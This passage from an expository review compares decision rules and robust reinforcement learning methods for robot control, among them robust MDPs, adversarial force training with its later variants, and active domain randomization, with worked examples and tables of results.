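# Worst-case return or worst-case regret: robust Markov decision processes, adversarial training, active domain randomization and regret-based environment design compared

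## Training an agent for conditions that are not known in advance

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Engineers usually train agents that control robots in a simulator, because real robots are slow, expensive and easy to break. The simulator's physics depends on numerical values that nobody knows for a floor the robot has not yet walked on. Robust reinforcement learning studies how to train the agent despite this uncertainty. Four approaches differ mainly in the conditions under which the agent practises. Robust Markov decision processes and robust adversarial reinforcement learning concentrate on conditions where the agent earns the least reward. Active domain randomization favours conditions where the agent behaves differently from normal. Regret-based environment design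 looks for conditions where the agent's reward falls furthest short of what was achievable.

A walking humanoid robot, for example, may meet any floor from rubber matting to something close to ice, and people may bump into it. *MASH* (2025), a paper on humanoid locomotion, trains the robot with a friction coefficient drawn at random between 0.1 and 1.2 and an external push between −20 and 20 newtons, along with nine other randomized quantities such as link mass and motor delay. Every value within a range is equally likely. This method is called domain randomization, and it is still ordinary practice. *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* (Zeng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) randomizes friction and the mass of the robot's hands, and simulates pushes by suddenly changing the robot's velocity from time to time.

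### The problem in symbols

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states (here the robot's joint angles and speeds), a set of actions (motor commands), a reward for each step, a distribution over starting states, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state given the current state and action. A policy π is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random. Its return in one episode is the discounted sum of the rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

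All of this assumes a single known set of transition probabilities. If the friction changes, the same motor command leads to a different next state, so the humanoid's simulator describes a family of MDPs, one for each setting of the features left open. Those features are the environment parameters, θ, and V(π, θ) is the expected return of policy π when θ is the true setting. The settings the policy must cope with form the uncertainty set, Θ. For the *MASH* robot, Θ is an eleven-dimensional box. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) uses a finite list of candidate MDPs instead. *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002) attaches a set of possible transition probabilities directly to each state and action, to account for errors in probabilities estimated from past data.

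Friction stays constant while the robot is on one floor, but pushes change from moment to moment. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the regret-based method PAIRED, covers both cases by letting θ be a sequence with one entry per time step.

The policy usually cannot observe θ. A robot, for example, has joint sensors but no friction meter. One policy therefore has to work on every floor, while V*(θ), the highest expected return that any policy achieves at θ, may come from a different policy on each floor. Memory narrows the gap between the single policy's return and V*(θ), because a slip on the first step reveals the friction. Lutz and colleagues rule memory out because a policy with memory could identify its MDP and switch to behaviour made for it, which would in effect make it several policies.

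### Three rules for choosing a policy

Suppose training can produce either a long, fast stride that gets a high return on carpet but makes the agent fall on ice, or a shuffle that gets a small return everywhere. Neither is better at every θ, so the goal of doing well across Θ doesn't determine which to choose until someone decides how much weight to give each environment. Decision theorists had already studied this problem as decisions under ignorance, where outcomes depend on an unknown state of the world and the chooser can't assign probabilities to the possible states. Three of their rules recur in reinforcement learning.

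Laplace's rule treats every environment as equally likely and maximizes the average return:

max_π E[V(π, θ)], with θ uniform on Θ

Wald's rule, maximin, looks only at the environment where the policy does worst:

max_π min_θ V(π, θ)

Savage's rule, minimax regret, subtracts the achievable return before it looks for the worst case. The regret of π at θ is V*(θ) − V(π, θ), for one environment at a time and with no summing over the course of training, and the rule is:

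min_π max_θ [V*(θ) − V(π, θ)]

A table from the appendix of Dennis and colleagues' paper shows how maximin and minimax regret differ, using only two policies and two environments. The last two columns can be calculated from the returns.

| Policy | Return in θ₁ | Return in θ₂ | Lowest return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| B | 100 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The best achievable return is 100 in θ₁ and 0 in θ₂, so policy A has a regret of 100 in θ₁ and policy B has a regret of 1 in θ₂. Maximin selects A because its worst return is 0, while B's is −1. Minimax regret selects B. For a walking robot, θ₁ could be an ordinary floor and θ₂ a floor on which no gait makes progress. Policy A is then the robot that stands still, and maximin selects it because B loses one point on a floor where no policy could gain any. Maximin would still select A if the 100 were a million. Minimax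 regret also takes large losses into account. If B lost 1,000 on the bad floor instead of 1, and the best return in θ₁ were still 100, B's largest regret would be 1,000 and minimax regret would select A.

Laplace's rule selects B here, as minimax regret does, because B averages 49.5 and A averages 0. The two rules select different policies in a second example from the same appendix, which has five environments. One policy returns 75 in all of them, and each of five riskier policies returns 0 in a different environment and 100 in the other four. Laplace's rule ranks the risky policies above the steady one because they average 80. Maximin selects the steady policy (75 against 0), and so does minimax regret (25 against 100). Both results change if randomized policies are allowed. An agent that picks one of the five risky policies at random before each episode has an expected return of 80 in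 every environment and a largest regret of 20. It beats the steady policy under all three rules, but still returns 0 a fifth of the time.

### Where the rules come from and what each gives up

The rules are much older than their use in machine learning. *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature* (Gustafsson, 2022) traces the equal-probability principle to Laplace in 1774, maximin to Wald's book of 1950 and minimax regret to Savage in 1951. Sinn (1980) dates Wald's criterion to 1945 and credits minimax regret to Niehans (1948) as well as Savage. According to the web page *The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis*, Wald adapted an idea from von Neumann's game theory by treating the unknown state of the world, "Nature", as a hostile player. Milnor (1951) then used axioms to study such criteria in *Games Against Nature*, a memorandum for the research institute RAND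 that came out in a book in 1954. Dennis and colleagues take their names for the rules from Milnor.

Each rule violates some axiom that seems hard to give up. Laplace's rule depends on how one divides up the possibilities. In Gustafsson's example, one option pays 8 or 2 and another pays 1 or 7, so their averages are 5 and 4. If the second state is split into two identical copies and all three states get equal probability, the averages swap. Robot training has the same problem with continuous parameters such as friction, where a uniform distribution gives a different training programme depending on the scale used. If friction is uniform between 0.1 and 1.2, about 23 per cent of episodes have a coefficient below 0.35, but if the logarithm of friction is uniform over the same range, about half of them do.

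Maximin can fail to reward a clear improvement. If policy B in the table returned 100 and 0, it would never do worse than A and would sometimes do far better, but maximin would rank the two as equal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about environments that no policy can solve. If Θ contains one such environment, every policy has the same lowest return, so maximin gives the agent no reason to do better in the others.

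Minimax regret can also rank a policy equal to one that is plainly better. More peculiarly, its ranking of two policies can depend on a third. If the table also includes a policy C that returns −200 in θ₁ and 200 in θ₂, the best achievable return in θ₂ rises to 200. The largest regrets become 200 for A, 201 for B and 300 for C, so the choice moves from B to A even though C is the worst of the three by this criterion. Regret is therefore only as meaningful as the set of policies that defines "achievable". This matters in practice because a training algorithm rarely has access to V*(θ) and must use a substitute.

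Switching to another rule does not remove the problem, because Gustafsson proves that no rule can satisfy all of five conditions that are each plausible alone. Two of these conditions are that duplicating a state changes nothing and that adding an option does not change how the others are ranked.

### Nash equilibrium and conditional value at risk

Maximin and minimax regret both contain an inner search for the worst θ, which a second player, the adversary, can perform. If the adversary gains exactly what the agent loses, the two play a zero-sum game. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In a finite zero-sum game, the agent's equilibrium strategy also gives it the best possible worst-case guarantee.

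When the agent and adversary compete over return, the two-by-two table has an equilibrium in which the agent plays A and the adversary plays θ₂. When they compete over regret, both randomize at equilibrium. The agent plays B with probability 100/101 and A otherwise, while the adversary chooses θ₁ with probability 1/101 and θ₂ otherwise. The expected regret is 100/101, slightly below the 1 that B alone guarantees. Two learning programs trained against each other may not reach such an equilibrium. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own method, whose guarantee assumes that an equilibrium has been reached.

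Conditional value at risk (CVaR) lies between the average and the worst case. It is the average return over the worst fraction α of cases, so α = 1 gives the ordinary average and an α close to 0 gives nearly the minimum. In the example with five equally likely environments, the steady policy scores 75 at every α, while a risky one scores 0 at α = 0.2 and reaches 75 only at α = 0.8. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) name CVaR as their aim. They object to the plain average because it assumes a known distribution over the physics and because many policies trained for it are likely to fail in a different environment. Their running example is a simulated walker trained on carpet and tested on ice.

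### Which approach follows which rule

Domain randomization follows Laplace's rule of treating unknown conditions as equally likely. A robust MDP allows a range of transition probabilities instead of fixing them, and planners solve it by Wald's maximin rule, which maximizes the worst-case return. Iyengar calls the approach maximin, and Lutz and colleagues report that robust MDP methods have mostly used that objective. The method of Pinto and colleagues is also maximin, since it trains the robot against an adversary that applies forces to lower its return. PAIRED aims at minimax regret.

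Active domain randomization fits none of the three exactly. In *Active Domain Randomization* (Mehta, Diaz and colleagues, 2019), the component that proposes environments earns reward when a classifier can tell the agent's behaviour there from its behaviour in a fixed reference environment. Mehta, Diaz and colleagues treat this as a proxy for difficulty. The signal is neither return nor regret, because a robot that shortens its steps on ice and keeps walking behaves differently without having performed badly. Dennis and colleagues describe the method as learning which parameter values cause the biggest drop in performance relative to the reference. That description is closer to the method's purpose than to what its reward measures.

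The word "minimax" is confusing in this literature. Pinto and colleagues use it for their objective, and Dennis and colleagues use "minimax adversarial training" for methods that their own table lists under maximin. The usage is defensible, because maximizing the lowest return is the same as minimizing the highest loss when loss is the negative of return. But it makes "minimax" easy to confuse with "minimax regret", a rule that picks the opposite policy in the two-by-two table.

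Iyengar (2005) and El Ghaoui and Nilim (2005) published journal papers on robust dynamic programming within months of each other. Iyengar's results depend on an independence assumption called rectangularity, which means that the worst-case choice of transition probabilities at one state does not restrict the choice at another. The paper cites work on the problem from as early as 1973. Training against adversarial forces followed in 2017, active domain randomization in 2019 and PAIRED in 2020. Researchers still work on both kinds of adversary. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) trains controllers against learned forces, and *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) treats environment design as a minimax-regret game between a teacher and a student.

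## Robust adversarial reinforcement learning: an adversary that applies forces

Planning in a robust MDP requires specifying which transition probabilities are possible in every state. This is infeasible for HalfCheetah, a standard simulated two-legged runner whose state consists of 17 continuous joint angles and velocities. Pinto and colleagues' method, robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), replaces these specifications with a second learning program that applies forces to the robot during training. An exact solution to a robust MDP guarantees a minimum return whenever the true transition probabilities lie in the specified set. RARL keeps the maximin aim but gives up this guarantee.

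### A modelling error as an extra force

The method rests on an idea from control theory, that errors in a simulator's physics can be treated as extra forces on the robot. If the real friction is higher than the simulated friction, the robot moves as though an extra force at the contact points opposed its motion. By Newton's second law, a torso that is heavier by Δm moves like the original torso with an added force Δm(g − a), where g is the acceleration due to gravity and a is the torso's own acceleration. An unmodelled extra kilogram thus acts like a downward force of about 9.8 newtons when the torso is not accelerating. A policy that copes with every force up to some size should also cope with every modelling error whose effect such a force can reproduce.

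H-infinity control, a branch of control engineering, treats errors in the model as disturbances chosen by an adversary and looks for the controller that performs best under the worst of them. Morimoto and Doya applied this formulation to reinforcement learning in 2005, training a "disturber" to work against the controller. Pinto and colleagues later extended it to neural networks.

"Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning" gives two reasons for training the adversary instead of drawing pushes at random. The space of possible disturbances is so large that random sampling would rarely find the damaging ones, and an adversary that never changed would let the agent overfit to its particular pushes. The adversary can also push where the robot has no motors, so a designer can aim it at known weak points.

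### The alternating algorithm

At each time step both players observe the state. The agent, which Pinto and colleagues call the protagonist, chooses a motor command, and at the same moment the adversary chooses a force. The simulator applies both and produces a reward r. The agent receives r and the adversary receives −r, so the game is zero-sum. Training then runs as follows:

1. Both policies start as neural networks with random weights.
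2. The adversary's weights stay fixed while the agent plays a batch of episodes against it and updates its own policy to raise the return. This step repeats a set number of times.
3. The agent's weights stay fixed while the adversary plays new episodes and updates its policy to lower the agent's return, again a set number of times.
4. The program goes back to step 2 and continues for a chosen number of rounds.

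The forces differ from task to task. In HalfCheetah, the adversary pushes the torso and both feet, with a two-dimensional force on each. In Walker2d, another two-legged robot, it pushes only the feet, and in Hopper it pushes the robot's single foot. In Swimmer, a chain of three links in a viscous fluid, it pushes the centre of the chain. In InvertedPendulum, a pole balanced on a moving cart, it pushes the centre of the pole.

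### The force limit as an uncertainty set

The designer also caps the size of the force. Each permitted force in a given state leads to its own probabilities for the next state, so the cap implicitly defines a set of possible transition probabilities. If F is the limit, the set at state s is

𝒫(s) = { P_ν(· | s, a) for all commands a : ν is a probability distribution over forces no larger than F }

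where P_ν averages the transition probabilities over the adversary's random choice of force.

The timing of the moves determines what kind of robust MDP this is. The adversary picks its force without seeing the motor command, so its choice at a state fixes the transition probabilities for every command there. It can choose independently at each state, which makes the uncertainty set s-rectangular. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, shows that s-rectangular robust MDPs correspond to games with simultaneous moves. If the adversary saw the command before choosing its force, the game would be turn-based and the uncertainty set would be sa-rectangular, with a separate choice for each state and action. The agent's guaranteed return would then be the same or lower.

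Players in a game may randomize and react to each other's past moves, whereas the adversary in a standard robust MDP, usually called nature, fixes the transition probabilities once. Grand-Clément explains why this difference does not matter for discounted returns with finitely many states and agent actions and a convex, compact uncertainty set. Both players then have optimal strategies that depend only on the current state, and a single averaged set of probabilities can replace the adversary's randomizing. In a finite version of RARL, the agent's equilibrium policy is therefore the maximin policy of an s-rectangular robust MDP. If the reward also depends on the force, the uncertainty set must include rewards.

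The set of forces the adversary can apply differs from a range of frictions and masses. It includes disturbances that changes in friction would not produce, because the adversary can reverse its push at every step while friction stays constant on a given floor. It also omits some effects of changes in mass, because a force on Hopper's foot cannot in general reproduce the effect of a heavier torso. Even an exact equilibrium would guarantee the agent's return only under forces within the limit, so experiments are needed to test whether that return carries over to a different mass.

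RARL doesn't compute the equilibrium exactly. Pinto and colleagues note that the usual exact methods take time exponential in the number of actions, so they alternate between training the agent and the adversary. With neural networks, the return is a complicated function of both sets of weights, and alternating gradient steps may settle on a poor solution or never settle. They can fail to settle even in a simple game where the agent chooses a number x to raise the product xy and the adversary chooses y to lower it. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0, but small alternating gradient steps from any other starting point circle around it indefinitely. Zhang, Hu and Başar found in 2020 that RARL can be unstable even on linear-quadratic problems, a textbook case in control with linear dynamics and quadratic costs.

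### Does a stronger adversary mean a lower percentile?

Pinto and colleagues connect RARL to CVaR by reasoning that an adversary that lowers the return samples trajectories from the worst percentiles. The force limit then plays the role of the fraction α, with a stronger adversary corresponding to a lower percentile. They do not derive this correspondence, and it is only loosely true. Raising the limit gives the adversary more forces to choose from, so the worst return of a fixed policy cannot rise. But a percentile requires a probability distribution over cases, and a force limit doesn't define one.

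Suppose that pushes at test time are uniformly distributed between −20 and 20 newtons, and that the adversary can push with at most 10 newtons in either direction. One policy has a return of 100 without a push and loses two points per newton in either direction. The adversary can reduce its return to 80, and half of the test pushes would leave it with 80 or less. Another policy also starts from 100, but ignores positive pushes and loses four points per newton to negative ones. The adversary can reduce its return to 60, and a quarter of the test pushes would leave it with 60 or less. The same force limit therefore corresponds to the 50th percentile of returns for the first policy and the 25th for the second, so the percentile shifts as the policy changes during training. CVaR has an exact adversarial form, but its limit applies to probabilities instead of forces. The adversary may multiply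 the probability of any case by at most 1/α.

### The 2017 experiments

Pinto and colleagues tested RARL on the five tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Their baseline was Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), a learning algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy, without an adversary. RARL used TRPO for both players. They trained 50 policies per task from different random seeds, and reported these returns for the best one (mean ± one standard deviation):

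| Task | TRPO baseline | RARL | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | 1000 ± 0 | 1000 ± 0 | none |
| HalfCheetah | 5093 ± 44 | 5444 ± 97 | +6.9% |
| Walker2d | 5418 ± 87 | 5854 ± 159 | +8.0% |
| Hopper | 3614 ± 2.2 | 3590 ± 7.4 | −0.7% |
| Swimmer | 358 ± 2.4 | 354 ± 1.5 | −1.1% |

RARL wins two tasks in this table, ties one and narrowly loses two, but the best of 50 runs is a poor measure of a method meant to make training more reliable. Pinto and colleagues also sorted the policies by final return and plotted every percentile. RARL did clearly better in these plots on HalfCheetah, Swimmer and Hopper, including the two tasks where its best policy was slightly worse. RARL's average over all seeds was higher on every task except the pendulum, where both methods did equally well. A typical run therefore improved more than the best run did, even with no disturbance at test time.

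For a harder test, Pinto and colleagues froze each trained policy and trained a new adversary against it. RARL's policies held up better, as expected, since they had trained against similar adversaries. The tests with changed physics are more informative because they involve no adversary. For these, the policies were trained at the standard settings, then tested with a different mass for the torso, or for the pole in InvertedPendulum. The tests also varied friction for HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, and varied mass and friction together for Hopper and HalfCheetah. RARL kept more of its return in most of these conditions, though the results appear only as graphs. The mass tests on Hopper and Walker2d are the most interesting because their adversaries never applied forces to the torso.

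The adversary's behaviour also somewhat supports the idea that forces can stand in for changes in physical conditions. When Hopper's foot was on the ground, the adversary learned to counteract gravity and reduce friction, with roughly the effect of a slippery floor. With the pendulum, it exaggerated an existing tilt. If the cart was moving and the pole was upright, it pushed in the direction of travel, so the cart had to speed up further to keep the pole from falling.

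The experiments include no baseline with random pushes or randomized physics, so they cannot separate the benefit of a well-chosen force from the benefit of training with any disturbance at all.

### Failures in a vehicle-control study

Pinto and colleagues warned that very large forces make learning unstable, and that an unreasonably strong adversary can always stop the agent from succeeding. Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, ran into these problems with a simulated car that had to keep or change lanes. Their adversary could alter acceleration and steering by up to 20 per cent of the maximum. Under zero-sum training, some policies became too cautious to drive well, and others failed early in training and never recovered. In other cases the adversary pushed as hard as it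 could all the time, which made it predictable, and the agent overfitted to it.

They tried two changes. One gave the adversary a bonus for staying below its maximum disturbance, to encourage weak pushes while those were still enough. The other replaced alternating training with fictitious self-play, in which each player trains against an average of its opponent's past behaviour. They tested five policies over 500 runs each: an ordinary TRPO policy, and RARL and fictitious self-play with and without the bonus. Some tests used extreme or adversarial disturbances, while others limited how fast the car's steering could turn or varied the distance between its axles.

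Most of the robust methods did worse than ordinary TRPO on both driving efficiency and collisions, and Ma and colleagues describe both RARL variants and zero-sum self-play as poor on both measures. Only self-play with the bonus did well overall. It had no collisions under the extreme or adversarial disturbances and was safer in the modified cars, though it drove slightly less efficiently. Adding an adversary evidently does not guarantee a robust policy, and how the two players learn matters as much as whether an adversary is included.

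### Action-robust MDPs

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, had the adversary alter the robot's commands instead of applying forces to its body, so the designer no longer has to decide where forces should act. In the probabilistic version, the adversary's action replaces the robot's with probability α, which resembles an occasional shove. In the noisy version, the robot always executes (1 − α) times its own action plus α times the adversary's, which is closer to a constant interfering force such as extra weight.

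Some of the theory lost in RARL holds for the probabilistic version. Tessler and colleagues prove that it is a robust MDP with a convex, rectangular uncertainty set, and that some deterministic policy is optimal. Their exact algorithm finds the agent's best policy against the current adversary, then moves the adversary a fraction η of the way towards its best one-step response. Each round multiplies the error by at most 1 − η + γη, which is 0.995 when γ is 0.99 and η is 0.5. At each step, the uncertainty set lets the adversary redirect at most a share α of the probability. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) therefore relates the set to those based on total variation, a standard distance between probability distributions.

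None of this fully carries over to neural networks, and Tessler and colleagues call their deep version a heuristic. It still beat a non-robust baseline on most MuJoCo tasks, both with and without disturbances, but the probabilistic version did worse than its baseline on InvertedPendulum. They suggest this may be because the adversary was too strong for a balancing task or because they had tuned the settings on Hopper. They also found that giving the adversary more updates than the agent made results worse, although in theory the order of optimization should not matter for the probabilistic version.

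### Several adversaries instead of one

A different weakness appears even when training looks successful. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) give the example of a robot walking east while an adversary blows wind from the north or south. If the adversary settles on one direction in each state, the robot learns to lean against it and may become unstable when the wind stops. Adding random noise to the wind does not help much, because the gusts cancel out on average. A single adversary of the usual kind cannot teach the robot what it needs to learn, which is that a strong, persistent wind could come from either side.

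To keep the agent from overfitting to one adversary, Vinitsky and colleagues trained several from different random starting points and picked one at random for each episode. If the agent overfits to one, another can exploit this by applying different forces. They checked for overfitting by pairing agents with adversaries from other training runs. Agents trained against one adversary scored well against their own but very badly against the others. Agents trained against three held up against all of them.

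They also supplied the comparison with domain randomization that was missing in 2017. The table gives average returns over ten seeds on test environments with unfamiliar combinations of friction:

| Training | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 472 | 5592 | 2908 |
| One adversary | 913 | 5664 | 3206 |
| Three adversaries | 1598 | 6046 | 3272 |
| Five adversaries | 1565 | 6406 | 3203 |
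| Domain randomization | 1636 | 3656 | 3613 |

The population helps a lot on Hopper, moderately on HalfCheetah and hardly at all on Ant, a four-legged robot. Domain randomization is best on two of the three tasks, but it had the advantage of training on mass and friction ranges closely related to the tests. That advantage makes its collapse on HalfCheetah surprising. Vinitsky and colleagues found that the policy had specialized in low friction at the expense of everything else, and that a different friction range fixed the problem.

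On a separate set of Hopper environments, agents trained against a single adversary did slightly worse than agents trained without one (1094 against 1182), which conflicts with the 2017 results. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that the results differ because Pinto and colleagues hand-picked the forces their adversary could apply, while their own adversaries only added to the agent's motor commands. They do not claim to know why training against a population of adversaries works. On Hopper, test returns rose as the number of adversaries increased to three and then roughly declined, possibly because each adversary received less training.

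### The Stackelberg formulation

The fixes described so far still let the adversary make the task impossible. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a highway-merging task in which the adversary controls how aggressively another car drives. Under maximin training, the adversary learned within about 20 iterations to block the main lane before the agent could enter. The agent then learned only to drive into the end of the ramp.

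Huang and colleagues changed both the adversary's reward and the structure of the game. Their adversary maximizes

w · (−V(π, θ)) + (1 − w) · V*(θ)

where a separately trained "oracle" agent provides an estimate of V*(θ). With w = 1 this is the maximin adversary. With w = 0.5 it is half the regret, so the adversary gains nothing from an environment that no policy can solve. With w = 0 the adversary simply looks for the environment with the highest achievable return.

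The agent and the adversary play a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds. The agent leads because, in practice, someone chooses the policy before it is tested in the world. Each of the agent's updates accounts for how the adversary's best response will change. This requires second derivatives, and the computation they need grows with the square of the number of network weights.

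Setting w to 0.5 does not turn this into the minimax-regret rule, because the agent still maximizes its return against the adversary's response. In the two-policy table from the introduction, a regret-maximizing adversary responds to policy A with θ₁, where A returns 0, and to B with θ₂, where B returns −1. An agent that must choose one of the two policies without randomizing therefore picks A, which is also the maximin choice, whereas the minimax-regret choice is B. If the agent can randomize, it does best by playing B with probability slightly below 100/101, which is almost the minimax-regret mixture.

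In the merging task, the new adversary left the problem solvable, and the agent learned to merge and then move straight to the far lane. Huang and colleagues also tested LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing task, with delayed controls. Weights of 0.4 and 0.5 worked well, while 0.6 and 1 made the agent too conservative and 0 left it fragile. When they kept the regret-based reward fixed, Stackelberg updates gave steadier training than ordinary alternating gradients, so the two changes help separately.

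### Bounded-rationality curricula

Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, kept the fully adversarial opponent but introduced it gradually. Their method, QARL, starts with an adversary that acts at random. As a temperature setting falls towards zero, the adversary becomes less random and comes closer to always choosing its most damaging action. The algorithm draws temperatures from a probability distribution. It shifts that distribution towards zero only as far as the agent's estimated return stays above a threshold, and a further constraint prevents sudden jumps.

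Reddi and colleagues compared QARL with RARL on 15 MuJoCo problems, using ten seeds. They report averages relative to soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard learning algorithm, trained without an adversary. Against a new adversary trained to beat the finished policy, QARL's return was 4.2 per cent above SAC's, while RARL's was 5.7 per cent below it. When conditions such as mass and friction were changed, QARL scored 48.7 per cent above SAC and RARL 10.1 per cent above it.

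They also tried the more obvious curriculum of gradually raising the force limit with the same automatic schedule. It performed 14.7 per cent below SAC against an adversary and 3.3 per cent below SAC under changed conditions. Starting with small forces evidently does not have the same effect as starting with clumsy ones. In a maze where the adversary blew wind at a four-legged robot, QARL's robot learned to anchor itself with one leg while walking with the others, and it withstood winds four times as strong as in training. RARL's robot failed to solve the maze.

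### A risk-sensitive adversary

The most recent fix, from September 2026, penalizes the adversary for keeping the robot in risky states. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observed that a RARL walker spent much of its training nearly fallen over, where it had little to learn. Their method, RACER, builds on QARL and changes the adversary's reward from −r to −(r + R(s)), where the risk term R(s) grows when, for example, the torso drops below a set height. RACER also penalizes disagreement between the two networks that SAC uses to estimate future return, because SAC relies on the lower estimate and a large disagreement makes the agent too pessimistic.

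Wu and colleagues tested four tasks with five seeds, again training a new adversary against each finished policy:

| Task | RARL | QARL | RACER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-Run | 257.7 ± 50.3 | 253.5 ± 46.6 | 299.9 ± 46.7 |
| Hopper-Stand | 153.4 ± 111.5 | 145.3 ± 196.2 | 190.1 ± 190.7 |
| Cheetah-Run | 268.1 ± 52.0 | 292.9 ± 42.1 | 310.1 ± 27.0 |
| Cartpole-Balance | 497.8 ± 1.2 | 498.3 ± 0.6 | 498.5 ± 0.3 |

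RACER has the highest average on every task, but there were only five seeds and the differences are small compared with the spread. On Hopper-Stand, the standard deviation is as large as the average. QARL scores slightly below plain RARL on two of the four tasks, which weakens the case for it. SAC's score of 260.9 on Walker-Run is not comparable because Wu and colleagues did not test SAC against an adversary.

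The results for the disagreement penalty are erratic as well. On all four tasks, a coefficient of 0.0001 gave the best average, 0.001 did worse than no penalty, and 0.01 did better than no penalty. A real effect would probably vary more smoothly, so some of RACER's advantage may be noise. The altered reward also leads the adversary to avoid risky states instead of seeking the agent's lowest return, so even a perfect equilibrium of this game would not give the agent a maximin guarantee.

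## Active domain randomization: sampling where behaviour changes

Domain randomization, which has no adversary, beat adversarial training on two of the three tasks in Vinitsky and colleagues' comparison. Active domain randomization keeps domain randomization's fixed ranges but learns which settings within them to sample more often.

### What uniform sampling misses

Researchers trained robots in noisy simulators long before deep learning. In their review *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021) credit Jakobi and colleagues with arguably the first transfer from simulation to a real robot, in 1995, which relied on random noise in the simulated sensors and motors. Current methods vary the physics itself. Most draw each parameter independently from a uniform or normal distribution and keep it constant for an episode. Muratore and colleagues find no rigorous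 justification for this choice.

Under uniform sampling, the agent encounters hard settings only as often as they occur within the parameter ranges. In the spacecraft-landing task LunarLander, Mehta and colleagues varied the main engine's strength between 8 and 20 and found that weaker engines made landing harder. A quarter of uniform draws fall between 8 and 11. The share of hard settings shrinks quickly as parameters are added. If a robot arm struggles only when eight parameters are all in the lower half of their ranges, one draw in 256 will be difficult. In *VADRA*, Khirodkar, Yoo and Kitani (2018) similarly argued that uniform randomization of synthetic images for computer vision wastes computing time on easy examples.

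The mix of training environments affects how well an agent performs in LunarLander. Mehta and colleagues trained one agent only on engine strengths from 8 to 11 and another on the full range. The first agent did better across the full range, although it had never trained with a strong engine.

The simplest correction is to discard the easy cases, as Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016) did in *EPOpt* with the simulated robots Hopper and HalfCheetah. In each round they drew 240 versions of the robot with different torso masses, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia, and ran one episode with each. For the first 100 of 200 rounds they updated the policy on every episode, because discarding most of them from the start made learning unstable. After that they used only the 24 episodes with the lowest returns, which approximately maximizes CVaR with a worst fraction of 0.1. On a grid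 of test settings for Hopper, discarding the easy cases raised the 10th percentile of returns from 1354 to 2848 and lowered the average from 3224 to 3063. Halving the fraction to 0.05 reduced the 10th percentile to 2633 and the average to 2889.

EPOpt has to simulate all 240 episodes to find the 24 it uses. Active domain randomization is designed to avoid this waste by learning where to sample.

### The algorithm

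The method trains three kinds of neural network together. The agent learns the task, a group of samplers proposes environment parameters, and a classifier called the discriminator supplies the samplers' reward. Mehta and colleagues used 10 samplers for LunarLander and 15 for their other tasks. Each sampler is itself a small reinforcement learning agent. Its state is a parameter setting, with every range rescaled to between 0 and 1, and its action changes each parameter by up to 0.05. It restarts from a random setting every 50 steps.

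Training repeats these steps until the agent has taken a million steps in the proposed environments:

1. Each sampler proposes a setting θ, and the simulator builds the corresponding environment.
2. The agent runs an episode there, then runs another with the same policy in a reference environment, which has the simulator's default parameters.
3. The discriminator estimates whether the episode in the proposed environment came from there or from the reference. It judges each transition separately (a state, an action and the next state), and the algorithm averages its outputs over the episode.
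4. The samplers receive a higher reward the more confidently the discriminator identifies the episode as coming from a randomized environment.
5. The agent updates its policy using the task's ordinary reward and only the episodes from the proposed environments. The samplers and the discriminator update as well.

If τ is the record of an episode that policy π produces at θ, the sampler's reward is

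r(θ) = log D(randomized | τ)

where D is the probability that the discriminator assigns to the correct answer. The reward is about −0.69 when the discriminator can only guess, −0.11 when it is 90 per cent sure, and close to 0 when it is certain. The samplers therefore gain by proposing settings at which the agent's episodes look unlike its episodes in the reference environment.

With this reward alone, all the samplers could converge on the single most recognizable setting, and the agent would practise little else. The update rule, Stein variational policy gradient, includes a repulsion term to prevent this. For a sampler with network weights φᵢ, the update is

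φᵢ ← φᵢ + (η/N) Σⱼ [ k(φⱼ, φᵢ) ∇J(φⱼ) + λ ∇k(φⱼ, φᵢ) ]

where N is the number of samplers, η is the step size, J(φⱼ) is the expected return of sampler j and both gradients are with respect to φⱼ. The kernel k measures similarity. It is 1 for identical samplers and falls towards 0 as their weights move apart. The first term in the brackets moves each sampler towards higher reward and lets similar samplers share what they have learned. The second pushes sampler i away from samplers that resemble it, with a strength set by λ. *Curriculum in Gradient-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the effect as keeping the samplers, and therefore the training tasks, diverse. The link between the two is indirect, though, because the term separates the samplers' weights and two networks with different weights can still propose similar settings.

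### What the samplers optimize

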